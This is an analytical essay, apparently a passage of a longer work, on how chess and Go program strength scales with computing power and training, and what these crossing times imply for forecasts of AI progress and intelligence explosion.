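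How programmers tune their engines probably explains part of the curve's shape. In discussing his Stockfish test, Hippke noted that developers play most test games at very short time controls, which still allow a few million nodes per move, while the important tournaments use longer ones. He thought that nobody optimizes for much smaller searches. Stockfish's results at low node counts fit this. Blass (2018), in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, found that doubling from 100 to 200 nodes gained only 40 points over 8,000 games, while doubling from 3,125 to 6,250 gained 286. The gain from each doubling started to fall only after about 12,500 nodes. Doubling from 51 to 102 million nodes gained about 28 points in 100 games.

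The Rebel site's tests suggest why. Stockfish skips so many moves in its first few plies that ProDeo, a much weaker engine, scored 92 percent against Stockfish 8 when both searched 4 plies. At 12 plies, ProDeo scored 30 percent. The gain from doubling a very low node count therefore partly reflects how badly a modern engine plays under conditions its developers never considered. Tuning can't easily explain the flattening at long time controls, however, because developers have good reason to want strong play there, and engines of quite different designs show the same flattening.

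### Why matches between versions of one engine overstate gains

All of these doubling tests rely on self-play, which tends to exaggerate differences. Two copies of an engine share the same evaluation and blind spots, so the copy with more time finds nearly everything the other finds, plus a little more. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, gave this as a reason SSDF's ratings, which come from games against many different engines, showed a smaller gain from faster hardware than Thompson's experiments did. He guessed that the gain would be smaller still against humans, who differ more from engines than engines do from each other.

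In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared two measures of the progress from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13. The gain was 631 points in the project's self-tests but only 379 on the CCRL list, where the versions played many other engines. If self-play inflated the gains from extra thinking time by the same ratio, Houdini's last doubling would be worth about 41 points on CCRL instead of 68. The ratio for extra time could be quite different, though, because the newer Stockfish versions also had better software.

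Adding up the gains from many small steps may further exaggerate the total. Uri Blass suspected in the Houdini thread that a direct match at four times the nodes would show a smaller gap than two doublings added together. Laskos expected the opposite, if anything. In the Stockfish 9 matches on the Rebel site, three successive doublings from 40 moves in 15 seconds gained 109, 94 and 83 points, a total of 286, while a direct match with eight times the time gave 253. In five of the six other comparisons that the data allow, the sum was also larger than the direct result, by 5 to 28 points, and in the sixth it was 4 points smaller. None of these differences is significant on its own, and the comparisons share some games, so this is only weak evidence that the long ladders overstate the distance between top and bottom.

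The gap between self-tests and mixed lists is even wider for more recent releases. The Stockfish project reported that Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many game pairs as it lost. In Computer Chess Index ratings from March 2026, the two versions are only 7 to 17 points apart, depending on the time control. The project's tests start from unbalanced openings, so its figure reflects the choice of positions as well as self-play.

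### What top engines gain from speed today

In his 2026 thread, Blass wrote that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 points but that top engines now gain almost nothing from it. Another participant replied that one could then halve the thinking time repeatedly without losing any strength, which can't be true. But Blass had claimed only that the gain was close to zero, and some recent measurements are fairly close to that.

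In matches from March 2026, Stockfish 18 earned a rating of 3814 with one processor core, 3826 with two and 3836 with four. Each doubling of cores roughly doubled its speed in nodes per second. Another engine, Reckless 0.9.0, gained 12 and then 14 points from the same doublings. Each version played at least 2,000 games and the ratings have error margins of 2 or 3 points, so the gains are small but real. A second core helps somewhat less than a core that is twice as fast, because the two cores duplicate some of each other's work. But these were fast games, and the gains would probably be smaller in longer ones.

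About 92 percent of the games were draws. At that rate, a 12-point lead means that the faster engine wins about 5.7 games in 100 and loses 2.3. With extra speed, Stockfish still wins more than twice as often as it loses, although few games are decisive.

A rough calculation from older versions gives a higher figure. The Stockfish project says that upgrading from version 14 to version 17 lets users analyze games at least six times faster at about the same quality. On Computer Chess Index, the two versions are 113 points apart at the short time control, 61 at the long one and 75 at the very long one. If a sixfold increase in time (2.6 doublings) would close those gaps, each doubling is worth about 44 points in the short games and 24 to 29 in the longer ones. Since the project says "at least" six times, the true values may be lower. The estimate also combines two sources with different test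 conditions.

In the same ratings, engines are closer together when they have more time. Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 9 by 470 points at the short time control, by 338 at the long one and by 268 at the very long one. Stockfish 9 therefore gained about 200 points more than Stockfish 18 between the short and very long time controls, wherever each list sets its zero point. Differences between the newest versions can be very small. In February, SCCT (2026), another rating project, rated Stockfish 18 at 3803 and Stockfish 17 at 3800, with a margin of error of 5 points and 73 percent draws.

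The evidence for Leela is older and thinner. *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling* (Cscuile, 2018) reported gains of only 1 to 7 points per doubling above 400,000 nodes per move. Another user pointed out that Leela often searched more than 800,000 nodes per move in the main engine championship, so it would have been well into the range where extra search added little strength. The 2018 result came from a single network in Leela's first year, and Meloni's 2021 test stopped at 100,000 nodes. Leela's developers have since moved to larger networks with a different design, and their gains from extra search may level off at a different point.

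## Go from the first programs to AlphaZero, 1970 to 2018

Faster computers improved chess programs steadily from the 1970s on, but they helped Go programs much less. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 for his 1970 dissertation. At the end of 1997, Handtalk, then the leading program, played three young Taiwanese players who were training to become professionals. It began each game with a handicap of 11 stones already on the board and still lost to one of them.

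Amateur Go ranks rise from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, tracks the leading programs through their public games against humans. It counts the three trainees as amateur 6-dans, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of an average club player.

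### Why speed did not help at first

Alpha-beta search needs a quick way to judge the positions where it stops. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a fairly good estimate, but in Go all stones are alike, and whether a group survives can depend on stones on the other side of the board. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs eventually had to learn from games how to judge positions.

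Go also has far more possible moves than chess. After one move by each side, there are 400 possible positions in chess and 361 × 360, or about 130,000, in Go. Even with perfect move ordering, each ply near the start of a Go game multiplies the work by about 19 (the square root of 361), compared with about six in chess. A machine ten times as fast therefore searches only about 0.8 plies deeper in Go, compared with 1.3 in chess. The extra depth also helped little without a good way to evaluate positions. According to computer-go.info, more processor power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

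### Monte Carlo tree search

Early MCTS programs needed no evaluation formula because they judged positions by playing random games to the end. A single random game carries almost no information, but the average result of thousands gives a usable estimate of who is ahead.

The version that Go programmers adopted in 2006 is called UCT. At each step down the tree it picks the move with the highest

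Q + k × √(ln N / n)

where the symbols mean the same as in AlphaZero's later formula (Q is the move's average result, n and N are visit counts). That formula also contains a policy probability P. UCT has no network to supply one, so it has to try every move before it can favour any.

More simulations make the averages more reliable and the tree deeper, and many processors can work on the same tree at once. Extra processor power therefore began to make programs stronger again. On a small 9×9 board, a program soon reached 1 dan, an advanced amateur rank.

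The developers of MoGo, one of the new MCTS programs, moved to supercomputers in 2008, hoping to beat a professional on the full board. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) estimated the cost of the hardware behind Go programs and found two peaks, for MoGo in 2008 and AlphaGo in 2016. They cite an assessment that MCTS generally scales well but that a supercomputer should make it only slightly stronger. Late in 2014, programmers began to add deep neural networks, which proved very effective.

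### More than 30 years from beginner to champion

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the best player of all time, 4–1 in 2016, and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, concludes that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman level. She defines the human range as 30 kyu to at least 9 dan professional. The start date is uncertain because early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. These suggest that programs had passed human beginners by 1987, but they might have done so at any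 time after 1968. AI Impacts, the research group that published her estimate, puts the equivalent period for chess at around 50 years.

The end date is firmer. AlphaGo's win in a short match against Ke Jie doesn't prove that it was the better player, so Grace also uses a later result. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat him. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that score gives the new version a gamma about eight times the old one's (89/11), a lead of 363 Elo points. If the old version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half.

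How long Go programs took to cross the human range depends heavily on where the range begins. It took more than 30 years from beginner level, but about 20 from Handtalk's level in 1997. The win against Ke Jie came 19 months after the win against Fan Hui. In January 2015, nine months before the Fan Hui match, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) described Go programs as "not yet superhuman, but getting close" and grouped Go with chess as a game in which programs had improved gradually over decades. That was a fair description of progress through the amateur ranks, but programs passed through the professional ranks much faster.

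### Ratings against computing power

Thompson and colleagues measured how the strength of Go programs rose with the hardware they ran on. They worked out each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the handicap, then converted ranks to rating points with the European Go Federation's table. From the 1970s on, programs gained an average of 84 points a year. For the period since 1990, when better hardware data is available, a straight line through 104 results gives

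R = 1501 + 246 × log10(C)

where C is computing power in billions of operations per second. The gain of 246 points per tenfold increase is almost the same as the 242 points they found for chess. The standard error is 24, so the true slope probably lies between about 200 and 290.

Computing power explains 49 percent of the variation in ratings. Programs typically fall nearly 400 points from the line, which is about four amateur ranks at the 100 points per rank in the federation's table. This wide scatter is unsurprising, since the data combine years when extra speed hardly helped with years when it helped a lot.

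Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. To check for this, the researchers also compared the change in rating from one observation to the next with the change in computing power. The slope fell only slightly, to 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and remained highly significant, although computing power then explained just 24 percent of the variation. Go programs of the same period also ran on very different machines, which helps separate the effect of computing power from that of time. Programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs (graphics chips well suited to running neural networks) less than a year later. But the teams with the most hardware often had the most programmers too, so the historical curve still mixes gains from hardware with gains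 from software.

The paper is inconsistent about how fast computing power grew:

| Statement in the paper | Implied growth, 1990 to 2017 |
|---|---|
| Fitted growth of 95 percent a year | 70 million-fold |
| "A doubling every year" | 130 million-fold |
| Total given in the discussion of costs | 390 million-fold |
| Total given in the section on Go | 100 billion-fold |

The first three are all around 10^8. The last is about a thousand times higher and would require growth by a factor of about 2.6 every year.

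AlphaGo's unusually large hardware could account for much of the gap, because a total may compare the smallest machine with the largest, while a fitted trend describes typical programs. Programs deviate from the growth trend by a factor of about 8.5 in either direction (one standard error). If the earliest program was 1.5 standard errors below the trend and AlphaGo was 2 above, the ratio between them would be about 1,800 times what the trend predicts, enough to turn 10^8 into 10^11. Outliers of that size are to be expected among 109 programs. But the paper doesn't explain the 100 billion-fold figure, which may be an error, since the paper also gives a total of 390 million-fold.

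AlphaGo's computing power is hard to estimate. For the match against Lee Sedol, Thompson and colleagues combine numbers from two sources to count 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs and 48 TPUs (Google's own chips for neural networks). They treat each chip as 16 processors, which gives 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue had, and assume that each was 100 times better, for a total of about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. But they note that a single TPU contains about 65,000 multiplying units, and counting those individually would raise the estimate to about 650,000 times.

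The fitted line fails for the programs that followed. The paper gives a rating of 5135 for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 version, and 3800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. To reach 5135 on the line, a program would need about 6 × 10^23 operations per second, far more than any existing computer can perform, but AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs. Part of the mismatch comes from the rating scales, because human ranks end at 9 dan professional, so a table of ranks can't produce a rating of 5135. The bigger problem is that the line counts the hardware used in play but not in training.

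### What AlphaZero spent on training and on play

The first AlphaGo began by learning from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, and AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. AlphaGo used more hardware during play in its second match than in its first, but the stronger programs that followed used only four TPUs.

| Program | Opponent | Hardware in play | Result |
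|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Fan Hui | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Lee Sedol | about 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs, 48 TPUs | 4–1 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (3 days of training) | 4 TPUs for each program | 60–40 |

AlphaZero's Go network started from random play and trained for 34 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). In that time, 5,000 TPUs generated 21 million games, with 800 simulations per move, and another 64 TPUs updated the network. After 8 hours, AlphaZero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, in ratings based on games at one second per move.

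The 5,000 chips ran for a total of 170,000 TPU-hours. In the match against AlphaGo Zero, each program had one minute per move on four chips, or 240 TPU-seconds. If the chips were of the same type, generating the training games took as much chip time as 2.5 million moves at match speed, so nearly all the computing was done before the match began.

A score of 60–40 corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 144. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, so AlphaGo Zero could turn every training position into eight. AlphaZero trained without this advantage, because the method doesn't work in chess or shogi.

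These results show that training can replace a great deal of hardware during play, but not how much training compute it takes to replace a given amount of hardware, because the network and the training method changed between AlphaGo and AlphaZero along with the amount of compute.

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

Few researchers could afford thousands of chips. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type. KataGo's training took 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less than ELF's.

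Wu tested KataGo in three 400-game matches against ELF. KataGo led by 69 Elo points when each side ran 1,600 simulations per move. It led by 81 when each side had 9 seconds per move, enough for ELF to run 16,000 simulations, and by 96 when each had 7.5 seconds and ELF used a faster setup. The margins of error are about 36 points, so KataGo kept its lead with roughly ten times as much search.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one technique removed at a time.

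| Technique | Rating without it (full version: 1329) | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the number of simulations per move | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Extra exploration, removed from the training targets | 1276 | 1.25× |
| Giving the network information from the whole board | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | 1139 | 1.65× |
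| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55× |

The first technique addresses a conflict in how AlphaZero divides its training compute between playing more games and searching more on each move. The value output is trained on game results, and each game has only one, so it needs many games. The policy output is trained on the search, and a search that is too small rarely finds anything better than the policy's own first choice. KataGo ran a full search of 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and a quick search of 100 on the rest, for an average of 225. It later raised the numbers to 1,000 and 200, for an average of 400. AlphaZero used 800 on every move. Only KataGo's full searches served as training examples, while the quick ones reduced the compute needed to finish each game.

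Predicting who owns each point helps because a loss alone gives little information about what went wrong. If the network predicted that it would own a corner and then lost it, the prediction error is specific to that corner.

Together, the six techniques reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 9.1, with about 3.6 from the four general techniques and about 2.6 from the two that depend on Go. This leaves a factor of more than five in the fiftyfold saving unexplained. Wu thinks the short tests underestimate the savings, because several techniques were still becoming more effective when the tests ended, and attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. If computing power doubles every year, a fiftyfold saving is equivalent to between five and six years of hardware growth.

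KataGo's developers later used much more compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training behind the newest networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original run. This was still little more than half of what Facebook had used for ELF. The same paper describes an opponent that was trained specifically to beat KataGo and succeeded. A very high rating against ordinary opponents therefore doesn't guarantee good results against every opponent.

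### Why one training run takes days and the field took decades

A training run on a fixed set of chips uses compute at a constant rate, so its cumulative compute is proportional to elapsed time. Between times t1 and t2 it grows by log10(t2/t1) orders of magnitude, which makes growth extremely fast at the start. The table compares AlphaZero's 34 hours of training with a field whose computing power doubles every year.

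| Starting point in the run | Growth in cumulative compute by hour 34 | Years for the field to grow as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 122,400× | 17 |
| 1 minute | 2,040× | 11 |
| 1 hour | 34× | 5 |

KataGo's rating also rises faster with each tenfold increase in compute than the historical line does. We can estimate its slope from Wu's tests, because each saving in the table above shows how much earlier the full version had reached the lower rating. It was at 1139 after using 1/1.65 of the two-day compute, and at 1276 after using 1/1.25. The average slope from the first point to the end of the two days is about 870 points per tenfold increase. From the second point it is about 550, so the curve was already flattening. Both slopes are far above the historical line's 246 points. The comparison is rough because Wu's ratings come from games between versions of KataGo, which tends to stretch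 the scale.

Suppose the human range spans a round 3,000 points. At 246 points per tenfold increase in compute, crossing it takes 12.2 orders of magnitude more compute, or about 40 years of yearly doubling. At 750 points per tenfold increase, it takes four orders of magnitude, so a training run that entered the range after 12 seconds would leave it after 34 hours. Real training curves are not this straight, but the calculation shows that a program can cross the human range in days without a sudden leap in ability.

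The 34 hours of training also exclude most of the work behind AlphaZero. It started with tree search, which Go programmers adopted only in 2006, and the kind of deep network they began using in 2014. Its search settings came from AlphaGo Zero, whose developers had tuned them in earlier experiments. Training also required fast chips. On hardware 10^8 times slower, roughly the difference between 1990 and 2017 on the yearly doubling trend, the same run would have taken nearly 400,000 years.

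By 2020, with the method and the hardware available, several people had used Wu's published code to train a program from random play to the level of a strong amateur within days on a single GPU.

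## How many years hardware growth needs to cross the human chess range

Chess programs took about half a century to get from beginner level to world champion. Researchers have estimated both the programs' ratings and their computing power over that period, so chess is a good case for calculating how long programs take to cross the human range at a given rate of hardware growth.

The calculation has two steps:

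points per year = (Elo per tenfold × orders of magnitude of compute added per year) + software gain per year

years to cross = width of the range / points per year

Measured from 800, a typical beginner's rating, to 2882, the record that Magnus Carlsen set in May 2014, the human range spans 2,082 points. If a program gains 70 points per doubling of compute and hardware doubles every two years, hardware adds 35 points a year and the crossing takes 59 years. If better software adds another 15 points a year, for a total of 50, the crossing takes 42 years.

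The first formula should use the Elo gain per tenfold increase in computing power measured with a fixed program, because a historical slope may already include some of the gain from better software.

### The record since 1957

For their study of computing power, Thompson and colleagues collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They measured compute as the number of positions a program searches per second. A straight line through 31 programs gives

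R = 1078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

The standard error of the slope is 16 points, and compute explains 88 percent of the variation in ratings. Ratings typically differ from the fitted line by about 180 points. For Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions per second, the line predicts a rating of about 3090, which is 240 points above Regan's estimate for 1997.

Compute grew by 38 percent a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. At 242 Elo points per order of magnitude, that adds 34 points a year, so crossing the range from 800 to 2882 takes 61 years. Uncertainty in the slope alone means it could take about 54 to 71 years.

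Two other methods give a figure more directly. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a line to ratings over time and found a gain of 37.6 points a year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses the dates when programs entered and left the range. It starts in 1957 with Alex Bernstein's program, probably the first that could play a complete game, and ends in 2006, when SSDF rated Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above Garry Kasparov's record at the time of 2851.

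| Method | Points per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Slope times growth in compute | 34 | 61 |
| Trend in ratings over time | 37.6 | 55 |
| First and last dates | 43 | 49 |

The gap between the first two rows could be a software gain that the compute line misses, but it is within the uncertainty of the slope. The gap between the first row and the last probably comes more from the starting point. The 61-year figure is based on programs starting at 800, while the fitted lines seem to start much higher. If Thompson and colleagues count years from their first program, in 1957, their growth line begins at about 2.8 positions per second, which corresponds to a rating of about 1180. At 34 points a year, it would then take 50 years to reach 2882, in 2007, one year after AI Impacts' date.

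The estimates roughly agree on when programs passed the best humans, but not on how weak the first programs were. The evidence on that is poor, because no program played in a tournament until 1967 and any earlier rating is a guess. AI Impacts took its rating of 800 for 1957 from a diagram in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) and could not find his source. A 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles, also without sources, rates a machine above 1000 in about 1950, several years before Bernstein's program. AI Impacts preferred Moravec because he seemed more reliable and his figures make the range narrower. Thompson and colleagues also list Moravec's book as a source, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

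If Bernstein's program was at least as strong as a beginner, its exact rating doesn't affect the 49 years, because programs can't have entered the human range before they could play. The rating does affect the yearly gain. If Bernstein's program played at 1200, for example, programs gained 35 points a year instead of 43.

The end date is also debatable. Ending the crossing at Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats that match as the point where programs became superhuman. The page on crossing times instead uses 2006, when programs reached a higher rating, because winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player. But the 2006 date relies on SSDF's rather loose link to human ratings. If programs were gaining 50 points a year, an error of 100 points in that link would move the date by two years.

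Progress stayed roughly steady as programs passed the human champions. AI Impacts found that the highest year-end rating on SSDF's list rose in a nearly straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of normal progress. SSDF had started running some programs on a faster computer at about the same time as it added Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger program, so both changes contributed.

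One of Thompson and colleagues' checks gives much weaker support for the slope of 242. When they compared changes in rating with changes in compute, as they had for Go, the chess slope dropped to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 55. They describe the relationship as statistically significant in every field, but their table doesn't mark the chess result as significant. At 93 points, hardware growth alone would have needed 160 years to cross the range.

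This check is very demanding, because subtracting one uncertain rating from another combines their errors. The typical miss was also 1,767 points, almost the width of the human range, so the underlying data may be faulty. Experiments in which a program plays a faster copy of itself clearly show that speed helps, but the failed check is a reason to distrust the precision of the 242 points, and therefore of the 61 years.

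### Faster growth and narrower ranges

At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, crossing the full range takes about 400 million times as much compute (8.6 orders of magnitude). How long this takes depends on how fast compute grows. The table uses AI Impacts' reference points of 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional, and assumes no extra gain from software.

| Growth in compute | Points per year | 800 to 2882 | 1500 to 2882 | 2200 to 2882 |
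|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 percent a year | 34 | 61 years | 41 years | 20 years |
| Doubling every two years | 36 | 57 years | 38 years | 19 years |
| Doubling every year | 73 | 29 years | 19 years | 9 years |
| Fivefold every year | 169 | 12 years | 8 years | 4 years |

The same program can therefore seem to take 61 years to reach champion level if the count starts with beginners, or 20 if it starts with professionals. With fivefold growth, the step from professional to champion takes only four years, although the relation between compute and strength is the same.

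Fivefold growth is faster than in any of the five fields Thompson and colleagues studied. Their estimates range from 38 percent a year in chess to 145 percent in protein structure prediction, where they had data on only five systems. Growth in chess was also uneven. The cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, so later programs had to rely on cheaper chips instead of larger budgets.

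### One engine on faster hardware

These calculations assume that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. For a fixed engine the gain shrinks, as it did in the Houdini 3 matches. Between 2,000 and about 4 million nodes per move, eleven doublings (a factor of 2,048) added 1,920 points. If the upper end corresponds to a rating of about 3200, the lower end is about 1280, somewhat below an average player.

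If computing power doubles every two years, hardware growth would take Houdini across the human chess range in 22 years. The next table compares this with the time implied by the straight line of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, at the same doubling rate.

| Part of the range | Years on Houdini's curve | Years on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1280 to 1500 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1500 to 2200 | 5.5 | 19 |
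| 2200 to 2882 | 8.6 | 19 |
| 2882 to 3200 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Total | 22 | 53 |

On Houdini's curve, the 700 points from average player to professional take less time than the next 682 points to the human record. Gaining 200 points takes little more than a year at the bottom of the table and about three years near the level of a world champion. A falling curve therefore makes progress through the human range look fast at first and slow towards the end, even though hardware improves at a constant rate.

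Houdini, a single engine with no software improvements, would cross the range faster than the whole field did because its rating rises more steeply with computing speed. Both start at about the same level. At three minutes per move, 2,000 nodes per move is 11 positions per second, and at that speed Houdini is rated 1280 and the historical line gives about 1330. Houdini reaches 2882 with about 440,000 nodes per move, or 2,400 positions per second, where the historical line gives only about 1900.

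Part of the difference arises because Houdini's gains were measured in self-play, which inflates them. If it inflates them as much as in Stockfish's self-tests, the 1,920 points shrink to about 1,150, or 52 points a year, still more than the 36 on the straight line. The rest of the difference may come from better search, since modern engines gain more depth from each doubling. The 22 years are therefore an estimate of how long hardware growth would have needed if programmers had had Houdini's software from the start.

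### Grace's forecast from slow crossings

In her 2015 article, Grace used the chess record to consider how long an AI system would take to get from the level of an ordinary person to the level of Einstein. Programs had spent about four decades beating better and better chess players, and Go and poker looked similar. Backgammon took about two decades. The cases she found where programs went from subhuman to superhuman in years rather than decades were mostly easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic. She inferred that general AI would also take some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. A system that combined many gradually improving skills probably wouldn't improve much faster overall.

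The conversion formula shows that this inference depends on how fast compute grows and how many points each tenfold increase adds. Chess programs crossed the range slowly because they needed more than eight tenfold increases in compute and got one every seven years. A field that gets tenfold increases five times as often, or gains five times as many points from each, would cross in about 12 years. Grace recognized part of this problem, noting that hardware might have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while general AI might depend more on better algorithms or more training data.

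She also suggested that whatever algorithms the human brain uses might scale much better than chess programs do. She put the gain for chess programs at 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware, and for humans at very roughly 300 points per doubling of brain size. The human figure comes from a chain of estimates:

1. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so a doubling is about 7 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale.
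2. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about 1/3, so a doubling predicts a gain of about 2 standard deviations in intelligence.
3. One standard deviation in chess strength is about 300 points. If intelligence accounts for half of the differences between players, 2 standard deviations of intelligence are worth about 300 points.

Grace called the result very rough, and noted that Levitt's book *Genius in Chess* estimates 300 points without justifying it. The third step is also ambiguous. A gain of 300 points requires a correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and chess strength, which means intelligence explains only a quarter of the variance. If it explained half, the correlation would be 0.71 and the gain about 420 points.

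The second step is more doubtful because a correlation doesn't show what a larger brain would do. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a similar correlation of 0.3 but warns that childhood nutrition and resistance to parasites may affect both brain size and intelligence. If half of the correlation comes from such causes, the gain per doubling falls to 150 points. The data also come from people whose brains mostly differ in size by 10 or 20 percent. These data suggest that a person with a 10 percent larger brain might play about 40 points better, and the 300-point estimate relies on this trend continuing unchanged up to a brain twice the normal size.

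The figure for chess programs is too low for a comparison within the human range. The historical slope of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power is 73 per doubling, and Houdini gained at least 130 per doubling until it reached world-champion level. With these rates, the supposed advantage of brains is a factor of about two to four, and there may be none if the correlation is partly spurious.

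The comparison also mixes up compute used to choose moves with compute used to learn. An engine that searches twice as many nodes uses more compute to choose a move, but its evaluation stays the same. A person with a larger brain also had it throughout the years spent learning chess, which is more like training a larger neural network than giving a finished engine more time.

Several brains also don't add up to one larger brain. In 1999 Kasparov played an online game against a "World Team" with more than 50,000 participants, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. He won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky uses the game as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence considerably.

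If AI systems gained 300 points per doubling, they would cross the range in about 15 years instead of 61, assuming compute grew as it did in chess. Grace left open whether AI based on an understanding of human intelligence would scale this way.

A reader of Grace's article raised a different objection. The best chess players have both talent and many years of training, while beginners may lack only the training. The gap between ratings of 800 and 2882 is therefore a poor measure of how much people differ in general intelligence. The reader compared this to a language model that answers questions about British history much better after special training on the subject. Measuring the range of general ability requires comparing people with the same amount of practice, and that range could be much narrower. If so, chess programs might have crossed the part of the range that matters for Grace's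 question in far less than four decades.

### Felten's argument from linear progress

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the chess record to argue against an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, leading to runaway growth. In a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018, Felten pointed to a graph of the best chess ratings since the 1980s. The ratings had risen in a straight line, while computing power and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially. An earlier post, *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, described a similar pattern in Go, where each doubling of computing power brought a roughly constant gain once programs used Monte Carlo tree search.

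Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess. A machine's intelligence I would then improve at a rate proportional to its logarithm:

dI/dt = k × log(I)

Over a long time T, the solution grows roughly like T × log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, intelligence would increase about 15-fold, compared with 10-fold for linear growth. Felten wrote that nobody can know whether machine design is like chess, but he found similar diminishing returns very plausible.

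Some readers objected that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that replacing each rating with its exponential, which he called "ExpElo", would not change any predicted result. ExpElo is essentially the Bradley-Terry gamma, and chess programs improved exponentially on that scale. He still considered Elo more natural because it was invented long before the debate about AI and because the United States Chess Federation uses it to divide players into classes of equal width. One reader answered that the only real information is the players' ranking, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably true of chess, but said that the error rate is a natural measure for other tasks, such as image recognition.

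The choice of scale has no effect on crossing times. A program passes the world champion in the same year whether its strength is written as an Elo rating or as a gamma. But it has a large effect on Felten's growth model. A slope of 242 points per tenfold increase means that gamma grows as compute to the power of 0.6 (242/400). If a machine's ability to design other machines followed that rule, its intelligence would grow as

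dI/dt = k × I^0.6

The solution to this equation grows roughly like T to the power of 2.5, much faster than T × log(T). With an exponent of 1, growth would be exponential, and with a higher exponent, intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. An exponent of 1 corresponds to 120 points per doubling, and Houdini gained more than that from each of its first eight doublings. The same model can predict slow growth or an explosion from chess data, depending on the scale and which part of the curve is used.

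The scale causes a similar problem for Thompson and colleagues, who also conclude that linear gains require exponential growth in computing power. They fit the Elo rating itself as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.05. But the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would change that exponent, though not the exponent of 0.6 for gamma.

Felten also expected progress in chess to stop soon. If a player makes an imperfect move once in every 100 and a game lasts 50 moves, the player would get through about half the games without a mistake. The player would draw or win those games even against a perfect opponent, for a score of at least 25 percent, and so can't be more than about 200 rating points below perfection. Based on Regan's research, Felten put perfect play at about 3600 and AlphaZero at about 3500. At 50 points a year, that would leave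 only a couple more years of growth.

That forecast has not held up well. In the Computer Chess Index ratings from March 2026, Stockfish 18 is between 268 and 470 points ahead of Stockfish 9, which came out in early 2018. That is about 34 to 59 points a year, with the smallest gain in the slowest games. These ratings come only from games between engines, but they don't appear to have levelled off around 2020.

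The value of a skill may grow unevenly even if the skill itself grows steadily. According to Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, the value of AI for a task could rise in a brief step soon after AI passes human performance and change little before or after. But the equivalent step in chess takes between 15 and 23 years, if a program gains 34 to 50 rating points a year. Over that period, its rating goes from 382 points below the world champion's to 382 above, and its expected score against the champion rises from 10 to 90 percent.

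### Yudkowsky's reply

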